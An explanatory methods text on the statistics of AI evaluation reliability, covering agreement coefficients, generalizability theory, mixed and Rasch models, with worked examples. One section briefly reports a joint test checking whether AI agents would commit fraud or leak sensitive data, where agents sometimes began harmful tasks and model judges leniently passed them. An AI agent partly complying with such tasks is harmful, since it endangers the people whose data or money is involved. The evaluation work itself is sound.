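*Percent agreement* is the share of cases in which two results match. It is easy to understand but doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog gives the example of two people who label pictures by rolling a die and answer "guitar" only on a six. They would agree 72% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

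$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} .$$

The team calculates $p_e$, the rate at which two raters would match by chance, from how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It works for two raters who have both scored every transcript. For ordered categories, a weighted version counts "good" against "fair" as a smaller disagreement than "good" against "poor".

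*Krippendorff's alpha* compares disagreements instead:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e} .$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same transcript, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from all transcripts. Alpha works with any number of raters, with categorical or numerical ratings, and when some ratings are missing.

Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) needed that flexibility in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*. They collected diagnoses from 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, randomly assigning each doctor two of nine written cases. Alpha was 0.48 and chance agreement was about 13%, so two doctors gave the same diagnosis roughly 55% of the time. Doctors assigned the same case read the same description, apart from translation and small local adaptations, so differences in interviewing could not have caused the disagreement.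 Psychiatrists did not agree with one another significantly more than doctors still in training did.

*Gwet's AC1*, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two categories it is

$$p_e=2\pi(1-\pi) ,$$

where π is the average share of transcripts that the raters put in one of the categories. AC1 is meant for cases where one category is rare, and it also has a version for more than two raters.

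All these coefficients can compare sessions as well as raters, but the system's randomness then lowers them. If every probe has a 70% pass rate, identically run sessions agree 58% of the time. Chance agreement is also 58%, so kappa is 0 on average, however good the administrators are. If half the probes have a 95% pass rate and half have 45%, the expected kappa is about 0.30. A kappa of 0.30 between two administrators may therefore be the best possible result.

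The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog describes a method for comparing two groups of raters that can help here. It divides the kappa between the groups by the square root of each group's internal kappa. A team can treat each administrator's repeated sessions as a group. If the repeats have a kappa of 0.30 for both administrators and the kappa between them is 0.24, the result is

$$\frac{0.24}{\sqrt{0.30}\times\sqrt{0.30}}=0.8 .$$

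A ratio near 1 means that changing the administrator adds little disagreement beyond what randomness already causes, but the ratio is very unstable with only 40 probes.

### When failures are rare

Safety tests often produce few failures, and agreement coefficients can then differ widely. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 transcripts contains a harmful reply. They agree on 92 transcripts in both sets below.

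| | Rare harm | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters find no harm | 90 | 46 |
| Both find harm | 2 | 46 |
| Only rater 1 finds harm | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater 2 finds harm | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When harm is rare, each rater finds it in 6 transcripts out of 100. Kappa's chance agreement is

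$$0.94^2+0.06^2\approx 0.887 ,$$

so the raters achieved only 0.033 of a possible 0.113 above chance, which gives 0.29. AC1 puts chance agreement at

$$2\times0.06\times0.94\approx 0.113$$

and arrives at 0.91. When harm is common, both methods put chance agreement at 0.5 and give 0.84.

The same effect appears in real interviews. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* compares two interviews with each of 60 people. For persistent depressive disorder, which at least one interview found in 9 people, agreement was 93.3% and kappa was 0.68. For depressive disorders as a whole, found in 23 people, agreement was slightly lower, at 91.7%, but kappa was higher, at 0.81.

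### The dispute over coefficients

People who prefer AC1 argue that kappa makes careful raters look unreliable just because failures are rare. Kappa is also unstable in such data. If the raters had agreed that one more of the disputed transcripts in the rare-harm set was harmful, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42 and AC1 only from 0.91 to 0.92.

The objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when raters cannot recognise harm. Two people who each label a random 6% of transcripts as harmful would agree 88.7% of the time. Their kappa would be 0 and their AC1 about 0.87.

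The choice of coefficient depends on what the team will do with the verdicts. If it wants to know whether raters recognise the same failures, the low kappa is cause for concern, because both raters found harm in only 2 of the 10 transcripts where at least one did. If it only needs the overall failure rate, the disagreement matters less, because both raters arrived at 6%. Publishing all four counts lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

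Some studies use a prevalence-adjusted kappa. One is *Wender Utah Rating Scale-25 (WURS-25)*, which evaluates a Swedish translation of a questionnaire. For two categories, this coefficient is twice the percent agreement, expressed as a proportion, minus 1. It would be 0.84 for both sets of transcripts, so it gives no information beyond percent agreement.

### The dispute over thresholds

Many reports compare their coefficient with a fixed threshold, but thresholds vary. Boberg and colleagues describe a shift in psychiatry from the 1970s, when Spitzer and Fleiss considered only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory, to the DSM-5 field trials, which called 0.40–0.59 "good". Krippendorff's convention treats anything below 0.67 as poor. *Validity and reliability of the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview in Sub-Saharan Africa* uses 0.60 as its cutoff for good reliability but calls that cutoff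 arbitrary. On its scale, a coefficient of 0.55 would be "moderate".

Boberg and colleagues see the lower standards as a change in language that hid a lack of progress. The defence is that the newer trials were harder. According to Psychiatric News, some earlier trials used expert raters and compared clearly ill people with clearly healthy ones, leaving out the ambiguous cases that cause most errors. Both points can be true. A harder test helps explain a lower coefficient, but two clinicians who disagree still give the patient two different diagnoses.

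The choice of cases affects AI evaluations in the same way. A set of very easy and very hard probes will produce higher coefficients than a set of borderline ones, even if the administrators work the same way with both. A script doesn't guarantee a high coefficient. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* combined 57 studies and found only moderate reliability overall, with large differences between studies. The team's own repeat sessions are therefore a better standard for its administrators than a threshold from another field.

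### Coefficients for numerical scores

For scores from 0 to 100, exact matches are rare and the size of a disagreement matters. The usual measure is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the transcripts. Let $\sigma_t^2$ be the variance between transcripts, $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between raters' general levels of strictness, and $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining variance. For a single rater's score, the two main forms are

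$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}}=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}}=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2} .$$

Suppose rater 1 gives five transcripts 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points, and rater 2 gives them 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The consistency ICC is 1, because the raters rank and space the transcripts identically. The absolute-agreement ICC is 0.83, because rater 2 scores every transcript 10 points lower.

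Consistency is enough if both raters score the same transcripts from A and B, since the difference in strictness then cancels out. Absolute agreement matters if the raters divide the transcripts between them or if a system has to reach a fixed score, such as 70.

Each form also has a version for the average of *k* raters, which divides every variance in the denominator except $\sigma_t^2$ by *k*. In the example, averaging the two raters' scores raises the absolute-agreement ICC to 0.91. The team should report this version only if it will always average scores from *k* raters. Reporting it when one person scores each transcript makes the results look more reliable than they are.

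A panel's ICC can be much higher than a single rater's. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score 150 items from six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students had an ICC of 0.957 as a panel, which corresponds to about 0.65 for one student.

An ICC also depends on how much the transcripts differ. On a test of sentence similarity, the average scores of the students and the models differed by 10.2% of the scale, and the ICC between them was 0.91. On the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, they differed by less, 8.5% of the scale, but the ICC was only 0.52. This is partly because, when most answers are about equally good, even small disagreements are large compared with the real differences between answers. The team should also report the average disagreement in points.

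| Measure | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Always, as a first figure, together with the counts |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories, no missing ratings |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, or some transcripts without a score from everyone |
| Gwet's AC1 | One category is rare and the question is how often verdicts match |
| Consistency ICC | Numerical scores, with every rater scoring both systems equally |
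| Absolute-agreement ICC | Numerical scores, with raters dividing the transcripts or a fixed pass mark |

### Annotators in the third joint test

People can apply even clear categories differently. In another part of the third joint test, Seah and colleagues examined whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two agents worked on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Human annotators from the participating institutes marked each attempt as a pass, a fail or "not applicable". They could use "not applicable" when, for example, a technical failure made it impossible to judge the agent's safety.

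Some annotators chose pass or fail even in doubtful cases, while others readily chose "not applicable". This difference can change the pass rate, because the joint test calculates it by dividing by all tasks, including those marked "not applicable". Suppose 60 of 156 attempts are clear passes and 20 are doubtful. An annotator who passes half of the doubtful attempts reports a pass rate of 45%, while one who marks all 20 as "not applicable" reports 38%.

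Annotators also disagreed about whether the same attempt was harmful, sometimes because the task was ambiguous. For example, they had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Discussion resolved some of these cases, but Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on pass and fail conditions for ambiguous tasks before the evaluation.

Two language models also judged every attempt. Depending on the language, one model's verdict differed from the human verdict in 15–36% of cases and the other's in 23–41%. The models were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people failed the attempt because the agent had partly complied, but some model judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

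These rates leave out cases that the annotators marked "not applicable", because the model judges did not have that option. An annotator who uses that label for every difficult case therefore makes the model judge look more accurate. The rates also count two fail verdicts as a match, even if the reasons differ.

Disagreement at the upper end of these ranges looks worse when compared with chance. The agents passed about 35% of the tasks overall. A model judge that passed the same share at random would disagree with the annotators about 45% of the time, not much more than the observed 41%. The comparison is rough, because pass rates varied by language and the judges were more lenient than the annotators.

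The figures do not measure how often two people would have disagreed. Each institute annotated one to three languages, so differences between languages may also reflect differences between annotators. The institutes kept the model verdicts out of the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing annotators, although they could still consult the verdicts.

The scoring guide for the evaluation of A and B should list the situations that count as "not applicable", such as an error message before the first reply. The team should count how often each rater uses the label and calculate agreement twice, once with "not applicable" as a third category and once without the transcripts given that label.

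### Choosing a rating scale

Li and colleagues also tested whether the range of a scale affects agreement. Everyone scored the same 150 items on three scales and could use fractions on each scale.

| Scale | ICC within the human panel | ICC within the model panel | ICC between the panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

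The scale from 0 to 5 gave the closest agreement between people and models overall, but it made little difference to agreement among people. On MT-Bench, people and models agreed most closely on the scale from 0 to 10. With 25 items per benchmark, such differences could easily be due to chance. Because the scales allowed fractions, the experiment also doesn't show whether a few whole-number categories work better than many.

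A team that already scores from 0 to 100 has little reason to change, and it should not switch scales during an evaluation. Li and colleagues found that each model's MT-Bench scores on different scales had an average ICC of only 0.74, even after conversion to a common range.

The averages over all six benchmarks also hid low agreement on some of them. On the 0–5 scale, the model panel's ICC was 0.944 overall but 0.63 on MT-Bench and 0.57 on summaries, while the human panel's stayed at about 0.9 on both. If the 40 probes include factual questions and open conversations, the team should calculate agreement separately for each type.

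### More transcripts or more raters

A team with time for 240 ratings can score 240 transcripts once or 80 transcripts three times each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice with simulations based on five sets of human ratings. The simulations compared a model that matched the human ratings with one that was slightly worse, to find which way of dividing a fixed number of ratings detected the difference most reliably.

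The best number of raters per item depended on the measure. One or two worked best for four of the five datasets when the models had to match the majority opinion, but 40 to 240 worked best when they had to match the full range of opinions. In a later article, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) warn that the usual one to five raters are often too few. This warning applies mainly to capturing the range of opinions, since they advise adding items rather than raters for majority votes.

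The simulations treated every rating as independent, but in practice the same people rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by tracking who gave each rating. The number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy then rose from 500 to 2,500 for social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. A strict rater is strict on every item, so 100 ratings from one person contain less information than 100 from different people. Having three administrators score hundreds of transcripts is an extreme case of this problem.

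These studies consider only the cost of ratings, but in a hand-run evaluation each new transcript also requires a session. Let a session take $c_s$ minutes and a rating $c_r$ minutes. If the aim is a precise average score, the best number of raters per transcript is about

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{c_s\,\sigma_e^2}{c_r\,\sigma_t^2}} .$$

If a session takes 15 minutes, a rating takes 3 minutes, the standard deviation between transcripts is 20 points and random scoring errors are 10 points, the best number of raters per transcript, *K*, is about 1.1. One rater is therefore close to optimal, and the saved time can go into more sessions. The formula does not account for some raters being consistently stricter than others. Each rater should score equal numbers of transcripts from A and B so that these differences do not favour one system.

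The team still needs some transcripts scored by two raters to measure agreement. Scoring 100 of the 960 transcripts twice takes an extra five hours. If the raters agree on 92 of them, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, but the result may not hold for other raters. The 100 transcripts should cover both systems and every pair of raters equally, and come from the whole evaluation period, because raters can become stricter or more lenient over time.

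## Separating the effects of systems, administrators and machines

Agreement figures show how often administrators get different results, but not how much those differences could distort the gap between A and B. To find that out, a team has to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. It can then predict how precise the comparison would be with more probes, other machines or more people.

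### Generalizability theory

The standard method, *generalizability theory*, comes from educational testing, where the mark on an essay depends on the question and the examiner as well as on the student. Older test theory divides a score into a true value and a single error term, while generalizability theory also divides the error by source. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, traces the approach to a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam.

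Researchers begin with a *generalizability study*, in which they systematically vary the testing conditions. They use the results to estimate a *variance component* for each source of variation, which is the part of the total variation in scores due to that source. They then use these components in a *decision study* to calculate how reliable other designs would be, without collecting new data.

The full plan of 960 sessions can serve as a generalizability study for A and B. The example below assumes these components for the score of a single session:

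| Source | Variance component | Standard deviation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 25 | 5 | 3.4% |
| Administrator | 9 | 3 | 1.2% |
| Machine | 4 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Probe | 200 | 14.1 | 26.9% |
| System and administrator | 4 | 2 | 0.5% |
| System and machine | 2 | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| System and probe | 100 | 10 | 13.4% |
| Remainder | 400 | 20 | 53.8% |

All other interactions are zero. The standard deviations are easier to interpret than the components. For example, a typical administrator's sessions score about 3 points above or below the average.

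Administrators and their interaction with systems make up less than 2% of the total variance, but they matter more in the team's averages than that figure suggests. The team averages over 40 probes and only three administrators, so much less of the administrators' share averages out.

### From mean squares to components

The team cannot read the components directly from its averages, because the averages also contain noise. Suppose the three administrators average 72.5, 69 and 65.5 points over 320 sessions each. The variance of these averages is 12.25, although the administrator component is only 9. The rest comes from the interaction between systems and administrators, averaged over two systems, and from the remainder, averaged over 320 sessions:

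$$12.25 = 9+\frac{4}{2}+\frac{400}{320} .$$

Analysis of variance removes these extra parts by subtraction. It works with *mean squares*. The mean square for administrators is the variance of their averages multiplied by the number of sessions behind each average, which is 320 × 12.25 = 3,920. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, lists what each mean square contains on average in a study with three factors, and the same pattern extends to four. The assumed components would on average produce these mean squares:

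| Source | Mean square | Calculation of the component |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 400 | 400 |
| System and administrator | 1,040 | (1,040 − 400) / 160 = 4 |
| System and machine | 640 | (640 − 400) / 120 = 2 |
| System and probe | 1,600 | (1,600 − 400) / 12 = 100 |
| Administrator | 3,920 | (3,920 − 1,040) / 320 = 9 |
| Machine | 1,600 | (1,600 − 640) / 240 = 4 |
| Probe | 6,400 | (6,400 − 1,600) / 24 = 200 |
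| System | 14,480 | (14,480 − 1,040 − 640 − 1,600 + 2 × 400) / 480 = 25 |

The divisor is the number of sessions that share the same level or combination. For instance, one system and one administrator share 4 machines × 40 probes = 160 sessions. The last line subtracts three mean squares that each contain the remainder, but the remainder should be subtracted only once, so the line adds 400 back twice. With real data, the team would also calculate the interactions that this example sets to zero.

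Mean squares from real data vary around these values, so an estimated component can be negative. If the mean square for systems and machines were 350, its estimated component would be (350 − 400) / 120, or about −0.4. A variance cannot be negative, so researchers usually report zero. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which solves for 31 effects among five factors, keeps negative values while calculating the other components and sets them to zero only for reporting. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), an analysis of 14,400 essay scores, replaces negative estimates with zero before calculating its reliability coefficients. Hung (2026) points out in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* that such a zero means the design could not separate the effect from noise, so the effect may still exist.

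These formulas require the same number of sessions for every combination. If some are missing, the team can estimate the components with a *linear mixed model*, which statistical software fits to all available sessions. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, both methods gave the same components to three decimals, and deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001. But if sessions are missing because B crashes on difficult probes, they are not missing at random, and the software cannot correct for that.

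### What stays in the gap between A and B

In the crossed plan, each system's average covers the same administrators, machines and probes. Subtracting one average from the other gives

$$\bar Y_A-\bar Y_B=(\nu_A-\nu_B)+\frac{1}{3}\sum_a(\nu_{Aa}-\nu_{Ba})+\frac{1}{4}\sum_m(\nu_{Am}-\nu_{Bm})+\frac{1}{40}\sum_p(\nu_{Ap}-\nu_{Bp})+(\bar e_A-\bar e_B) .$$

If administrator 1 gets 3 extra points from both systems, each system's average rises by 1 point and the gap between them stays the same. If the extra points come from A only, A's average still rises by 1 point, so the gap grows by 1 point.

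To find the typical size of the error that remains, the team divides each component by the number of administrators, machines, probes or sessions it averages over. The sum counts twice because both systems have such errors:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{2\left(\frac{4}{3}+\frac{2}{4}+\frac{100}{40}+\frac{400}{480}\right)}\approx 3.2 .$$

Even if the team knew the variance components exactly, the gap would have to exceed about 6.3 points for a 95% interval to exclude zero. Estimates based on three administrators are far from exact. The interaction between systems and administrators accounts for only 0.5% of the variation between single sessions but 26% of the squared error in the gap. The interaction between systems and probes accounts for almost half of that error.

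### Comparing other plans

The same calculation works for plans that the team has not tried:

| Plan | Sessions | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three administrators, four machines, 40 probes, fully crossed | 960 | 3.2 |
| The same with 80 probes | 1,920 | 2.6 |
| The same with 40 probes and six administrators | 1,920 | 2.9 |
| The same with three administrators and unlimited probes | – | 1.9 |
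| Three administrators, each running both systems on a machine of their own, 160 probes | 960 | 2.6 |
| One administrator and one machine per system, 40 probes run 12 times each | 960 | 6.7 |

Doubling the probes helps more than doubling the administrators, because the interaction between systems and probes is the largest source of error. But even with unlimited probes, the interactions with three administrators and four machines leave a standard error of 1.9, so the team would need to involve more people to detect a 2-point gap.

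If each administrator uses only one machine, the team can run 160 probes instead of 40 in the same 960 sessions. This is as precise as the crossed plan would be with twice the work. However, the team has to write 120 more probes of similar quality, and it can no longer separate the effects of administrators from those of machines.

With one administrator and one machine per system, the effects are confounded, a consequence of using a single condition that Brennan (2022) also analyses. The administrator and machine components no longer cancel and have nothing to average over:

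$$\sqrt{2\left(9+4+4+2+\frac{100}{40}+\frac{400}{480}\right)}\approx 6.7 .$$

This figure is optimistic because it assumes that the remainder is pure chance. Repeating a probe 12 times with the same person averages out chance, but not the effect of how that person handles that probe with that system. If the remainder consisted entirely of such effects, the standard error would be 7.9. Even an unlimited number of different probes would reduce it only to about 6.2.

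Another mistake is to treat the 12 pairings of three administrators and four machines as 12 independent set-ups. Each administrator appears in four pairings, so one administrator's bias in favour of A affects all four. Ignoring this would give a standard error of about 2.7 instead of 3.2. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), in which a "probe" is a direction in a model's internal activity, reports a more serious case. The study used 36 ways of wrapping a question in other text, formed by combining two sets of six. Treating them as 36 independent versions gave a reliability coefficient of 0.629, while the correct analysis gave 0.257.

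### Coefficients for ranking and for absolute scores

Generalizability theory also summarises reliability in coefficients between 0 and 1. The *generalizability coefficient* suits questions about which system is better. It is the share of the variation between the systems' averages that comes from real differences between them:

$$E\rho^2=\frac{25}{25+\frac{4}{3}+\frac{2}{4}+\frac{100}{40}+\frac{400}{480}}=\frac{25}{30.2}\approx 0.83 .$$

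The *index of dependability* suits questions about a system's score on its own, such as whether A reaches 70 points. There is no second system to cancel the effects of lenient administrators or easy probes, so their components count as error too:

$$\Phi=\frac{25}{30.2+\frac{9}{3}+\frac{4}{4}+\frac{200}{40}}=\frac{25}{39.2}\approx 0.64 .$$

The standard error of a single system's score is about 3.8 points. If system A scores 72, the 95% interval runs from about 65 to 79, so the team can't say whether A would reach 70 with other administrators, machines and probes.

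Both coefficients depend on how different the systems are. If the system component were 4 instead of 25, the coefficient for ranking would fall from 0.83 to 0.44, although the estimate of the gap between A and B would be just as precise. With only two systems, the estimate of this component also comes from a single difference. Brennan warns that the coefficients almost always need supporting information, especially about the error variances. The standard error of the gap is more useful for comparing two systems.

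A high coefficient can also hide poor reliability for the best systems. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that a test provides almost no information about systems that pass nearly every item, even if it separates weaker ones well. If A and B both pass 39 of the 40 probes, more administrators will not help the team tell them apart.

### Who and what the result should apply to

These calculations treat administrators and machines as *random*, meaning that they stand for others the team might have used. A team can instead treat them as *fixed* and restrict its claim to the people and machines in the study. If a company will only use these four machines, a system's advantage on them is part of what the company wants to know rather than error. Treating the machines as fixed lowers the standard error of the gap from 3.2 to 3.1, and treating the administrators as fixed too lowers it to 2.6.

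Treating a factor as fixed always makes the result look more reliable. In Brennan's example of an essay test with three questions and two examiners, the coefficient for ranking students is 0.74. It rises to 0.88 if the claim covers only those three questions. Both figures are correct for their respective claims, so a report has to state which claim it makes. Treating machines as fixed is often reasonable, but administrators should usually be treated as random, because readers want to know whether another competent team would reach the same conclusion.

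### Gauge studies

Other fields have developed related methods, each suited to a different task:

| Method | Field | When a team would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge study | Manufacturing | As a quick check before the evaluation |
| Generalized linear mixed model | Statistics | When results are pass or fail, or sessions are missing |
| Many-facet Rasch model | Educational testing | To adjust scores when raters scored different transcripts |
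| Multi-reader design | Radiology | To compare two systems with the same people and probes |

Manufacturers use a *gauge repeatability and reproducibility study* to check a measuring instrument. In a typical plan, three operators each measure the same ten parts two or three times. Repeatability is calculated from the variation when the same operator measures the same part again, and reproducibility from the differences between operators, including any that appear only on particular parts.

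An AI team can copy this plan by treating probes as the parts and running them on one reference system. Ten probes, three administrators and two repeats take 60 sessions, or 15 hours. If the remainder in the example is pure chance, the variance between repeats would be 400 and the variance between administrators 13. Of that 13, 9 is the administrator component and 4 comes from how administrators differ with this particular system. The team can't separate these two amounts using only one system, although only the 9 cancels when systems are compared. Running the plan on both A and B takes 120 sessions and lets the team separate the two amounts.

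Thresholds from manufacturing do not carry over. A common rule rejects an instrument if its standard deviation is more than 30% of the total, and in this example it would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{400+13}{400+13+300}}\approx 76\% ,$$

where 300 is the variance between probes for one system. The rule makes sense for a factory that accepts or rejects a part after one measurement. An evaluation averages hundreds of sessions, so it can be useful even if single sessions are very noisy.

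### Mixed models for pass-or-fail results

For pass-or-fail results, a *generalized linear mixed model* adds up the effects on the log-odds of passing:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\mu+\nu_s+\nu_a+\nu_m+\nu_p+\nu_{sa}+\nu_{sm}+\nu_{sp} .$$

This formula has no residual term because the randomness is already in whether a session with probability *P* of passing passes or fails. Administrators, machines and probes are usually random effects. The systems can be fixed effects if the team wants to know only about A and B.

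An administrator's effect may cancel when two systems are compared on the log-odds scale but not when they are compared in percentage points. Suppose system A passes 90% of probes and system B passes 50% with administrator 2, and administrator 1 adds 0.5 to the log-odds of both. With administrator 1, the rates are 93.7% and 62.2%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to about 31. The gap depends on who ran the sessions even though the model contains no interaction between system and administrator. The team should check for interactions on the log-odds scale and also report pass rates for each administrator.

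Each added interaction makes the model harder to estimate. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests judging an additional term by whether it changes the conclusion, not just by its statistical significance. By that standard, the interaction between system and administrator nearly always belongs in the model, because omitting it can make the gap between systems look much more certain than it is.

### HiBayES and the third joint test

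*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits such models with Bayesian methods. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing which effects are plausible before seeing the data. The software combines the prior with the results and reports a *credible interval*, which contains the true effect with a stated probability if the model and prior are right.

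An important feature is *partial pooling*, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. Suppose administrator 3 has run only 10 sessions, which score 6 points higher than expected for those probes. With the components assumed above, the estimate of this person's effect is

$$6\times\frac{9}{9+\frac{400}{10}}\approx 1.1$$

points, because most of the 6 points is probably noise. If the average were still 6 points higher after 320 sessions, the estimate would be 5.3. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results.

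*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares a hierarchical model with three simpler methods. In a test of AI agents, when the amount of data varied, the model's estimates of the effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much as those of the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. Stable estimates are not necessarily accurate, because a prior that pulls every effect towards zero also makes estimates more stable.

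Seah and colleagues used HiBayES in the cybersecurity part of the third joint test, where models E and F attempted the tasks of two benchmarks, Intercode and the much harder Cybench. They compared several statistical models and chose one with these features:

- Tasks belonged to benchmarks, so the analysis could allow for one benchmark being harder.
- The number of successes per task followed a beta-binomial distribution, which allows more variation than independent attempts with a fixed chance of success.
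- The estimates for E and F were partially pooled.
- The explanatory factors were the token limit, the available tools, the agent's prompt and the temperature, with an interaction between model and temperature.

The priors were centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for main effects and 0.5 for interactions. The tighter prior on interactions helped the software reach a stable solution, but it also pulled the interaction estimates more strongly towards zero. A team that is mainly worried about an interaction should try a wider prior and see whether the result changes.

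The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Higher temperatures significantly reduced E's success rate but not F's. On Intercode, E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. E tended to do better than F, although their credible intervals overlapped slightly. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero, so requiring no overlap is a strict test.

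The result for tools shows why it matters which interactions the statistical model includes. In the raw data, E's success rate fell most when E lost its command-line tools, while F's success rate was similar whichever tool was missing. The chosen model allowed only temperature to affect E and F differently, so it estimated one effect of tools for both. That shared estimate would understate a loss that occurred mostly in E.

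Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran these tests, and each varied different settings. Seah and colleagues list no terms for the institute or its machines. If one institute's computers produced lower scores, the drop could be attributed to the settings that institute varied. The institutes reduced this risk by first running a common baseline. To use HiBayES for A and B, a team would add terms for administrators and machines and for their interactions with the system.

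### Many-facet Rasch models

A *many-facet Rasch model* also works on the log-odds scale, but its main purpose is to put everyone's scores on a common footing. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it for ratings of hateful comments on social media. For each question about a comment, the odds that a rater chooses rating *k* rather than the next lower one follow

$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating } k)}{P(\text{rating } k-1)}=\theta-(\delta+\alpha+\tau_k) .$$

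Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to endorse the question, α is the rater's severity and τ is the threshold for that rating. In an AI evaluation, θ could be the quality of a transcript.

Suppose rater 2 is 0.6 logits stricter than rater 1 and passes 60% of B's transcripts. If the transcripts are of similar quality, the model predicts that rater 1 would have passed about 73%. This adjustment works even if each rater scored only some of the transcripts, as long as enough of the scoring overlaps. If rater 1 scored only A and rater 2 only B, the model could not separate the raters' severity from the systems' quality.

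The adjustment assumes that a strict rater is equally strict with every system. If rater 2 is strict only with B, adjusting for average severity does not remove the bias. In the Rasch tradition, researchers treat such a mismatch as information about the raters or the questions, not as a reason to make the model more flexible. They can also add an interaction to locate the mismatch.

The model can reveal problems that agreement coefficients don't show. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate 5,990 comments. On a question about violence, they agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. But the thresholds were out of order, so successively higher ratings did not represent higher levels of hatefulness. A team with a five-point scale could have the same problem if its raters rarely use one of the points.

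*How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends using both generalizability theory, for planning, and the Rasch model, for identifying unusual raters. For a team of three, the Rasch model is most useful when the administrators have divided the scoring unevenly. If everyone scores equal numbers of transcripts from A and B, differences in how severely they score already cancel out.

### Multi-reader designs from radiology

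Radiologists differ in how well they read scans, so a comparison of two imaging methods needs several readers as well as many patients. In a *multi-reader, multi-case study*, every reader usually examines every case with both methods. The imaging methods correspond to systems A and B, the readers to administrators and the cases to probes.

The analysis compares the two methods by their average accuracy across readers. Its standard error accounts for how much the result could change with different readers and cases, which ordinary tests on the pooled readings do not. A reader's general skill cancels out, as in the comparison of A and B.

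Many of these studies measure accuracy by the chance that a reader finds a diseased case more suspicious than a healthy one. The method also works for yes-or-no verdicts. For example, *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compares its own statistical models with the binary version of iMRMC, a multi-reader analysis program.

The parallel is limited because a radiologist usually reads an existing image, while an administrator creates a new transcript. Running each probe more than once would show how much of the variation comes from creating the transcript. The usual design also has no term for the machine. If each administrator has their own machine, the team can treat each administrator and their machine as one reader and still validly compare A and B.

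Radiologists also reduce the workload by giving each group of readers a separate set of cases. With the assumed components, if three administrators each ran both systems on their own 160 probes, the standard error after 960 sessions would be about 2.5, compared with 2.6 if they shared the same 160 probes. That small gain would require 480 probes instead of 160, so it is worthwhile only if probes are easy to write.

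### Components in studies of AI scoring

No published AI study appears to cross human administrators, machines and systems. Recent studies have instead estimated variance components for prompts and raters, mostly in automated evaluations.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese student essays three times each. The judges accounted for 16.7% of the total variance, second only to the essays. The most lenient and the strictest judge differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all 12 judges' scores correlated similarly with human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56). If one judge scored system A and another scored system B, a difference this large could easily determine which system came out ahead.

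Each judge needed only one or two scores per essay to be consistent with itself, but averaging more scores did not make the judges as accurate as a second trained person. New versions of the judges shifted scores by up to 133 points. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five version changes. Human raters' scoring changes too, so rescoring a few old transcripts each week would be a sensible precaution.

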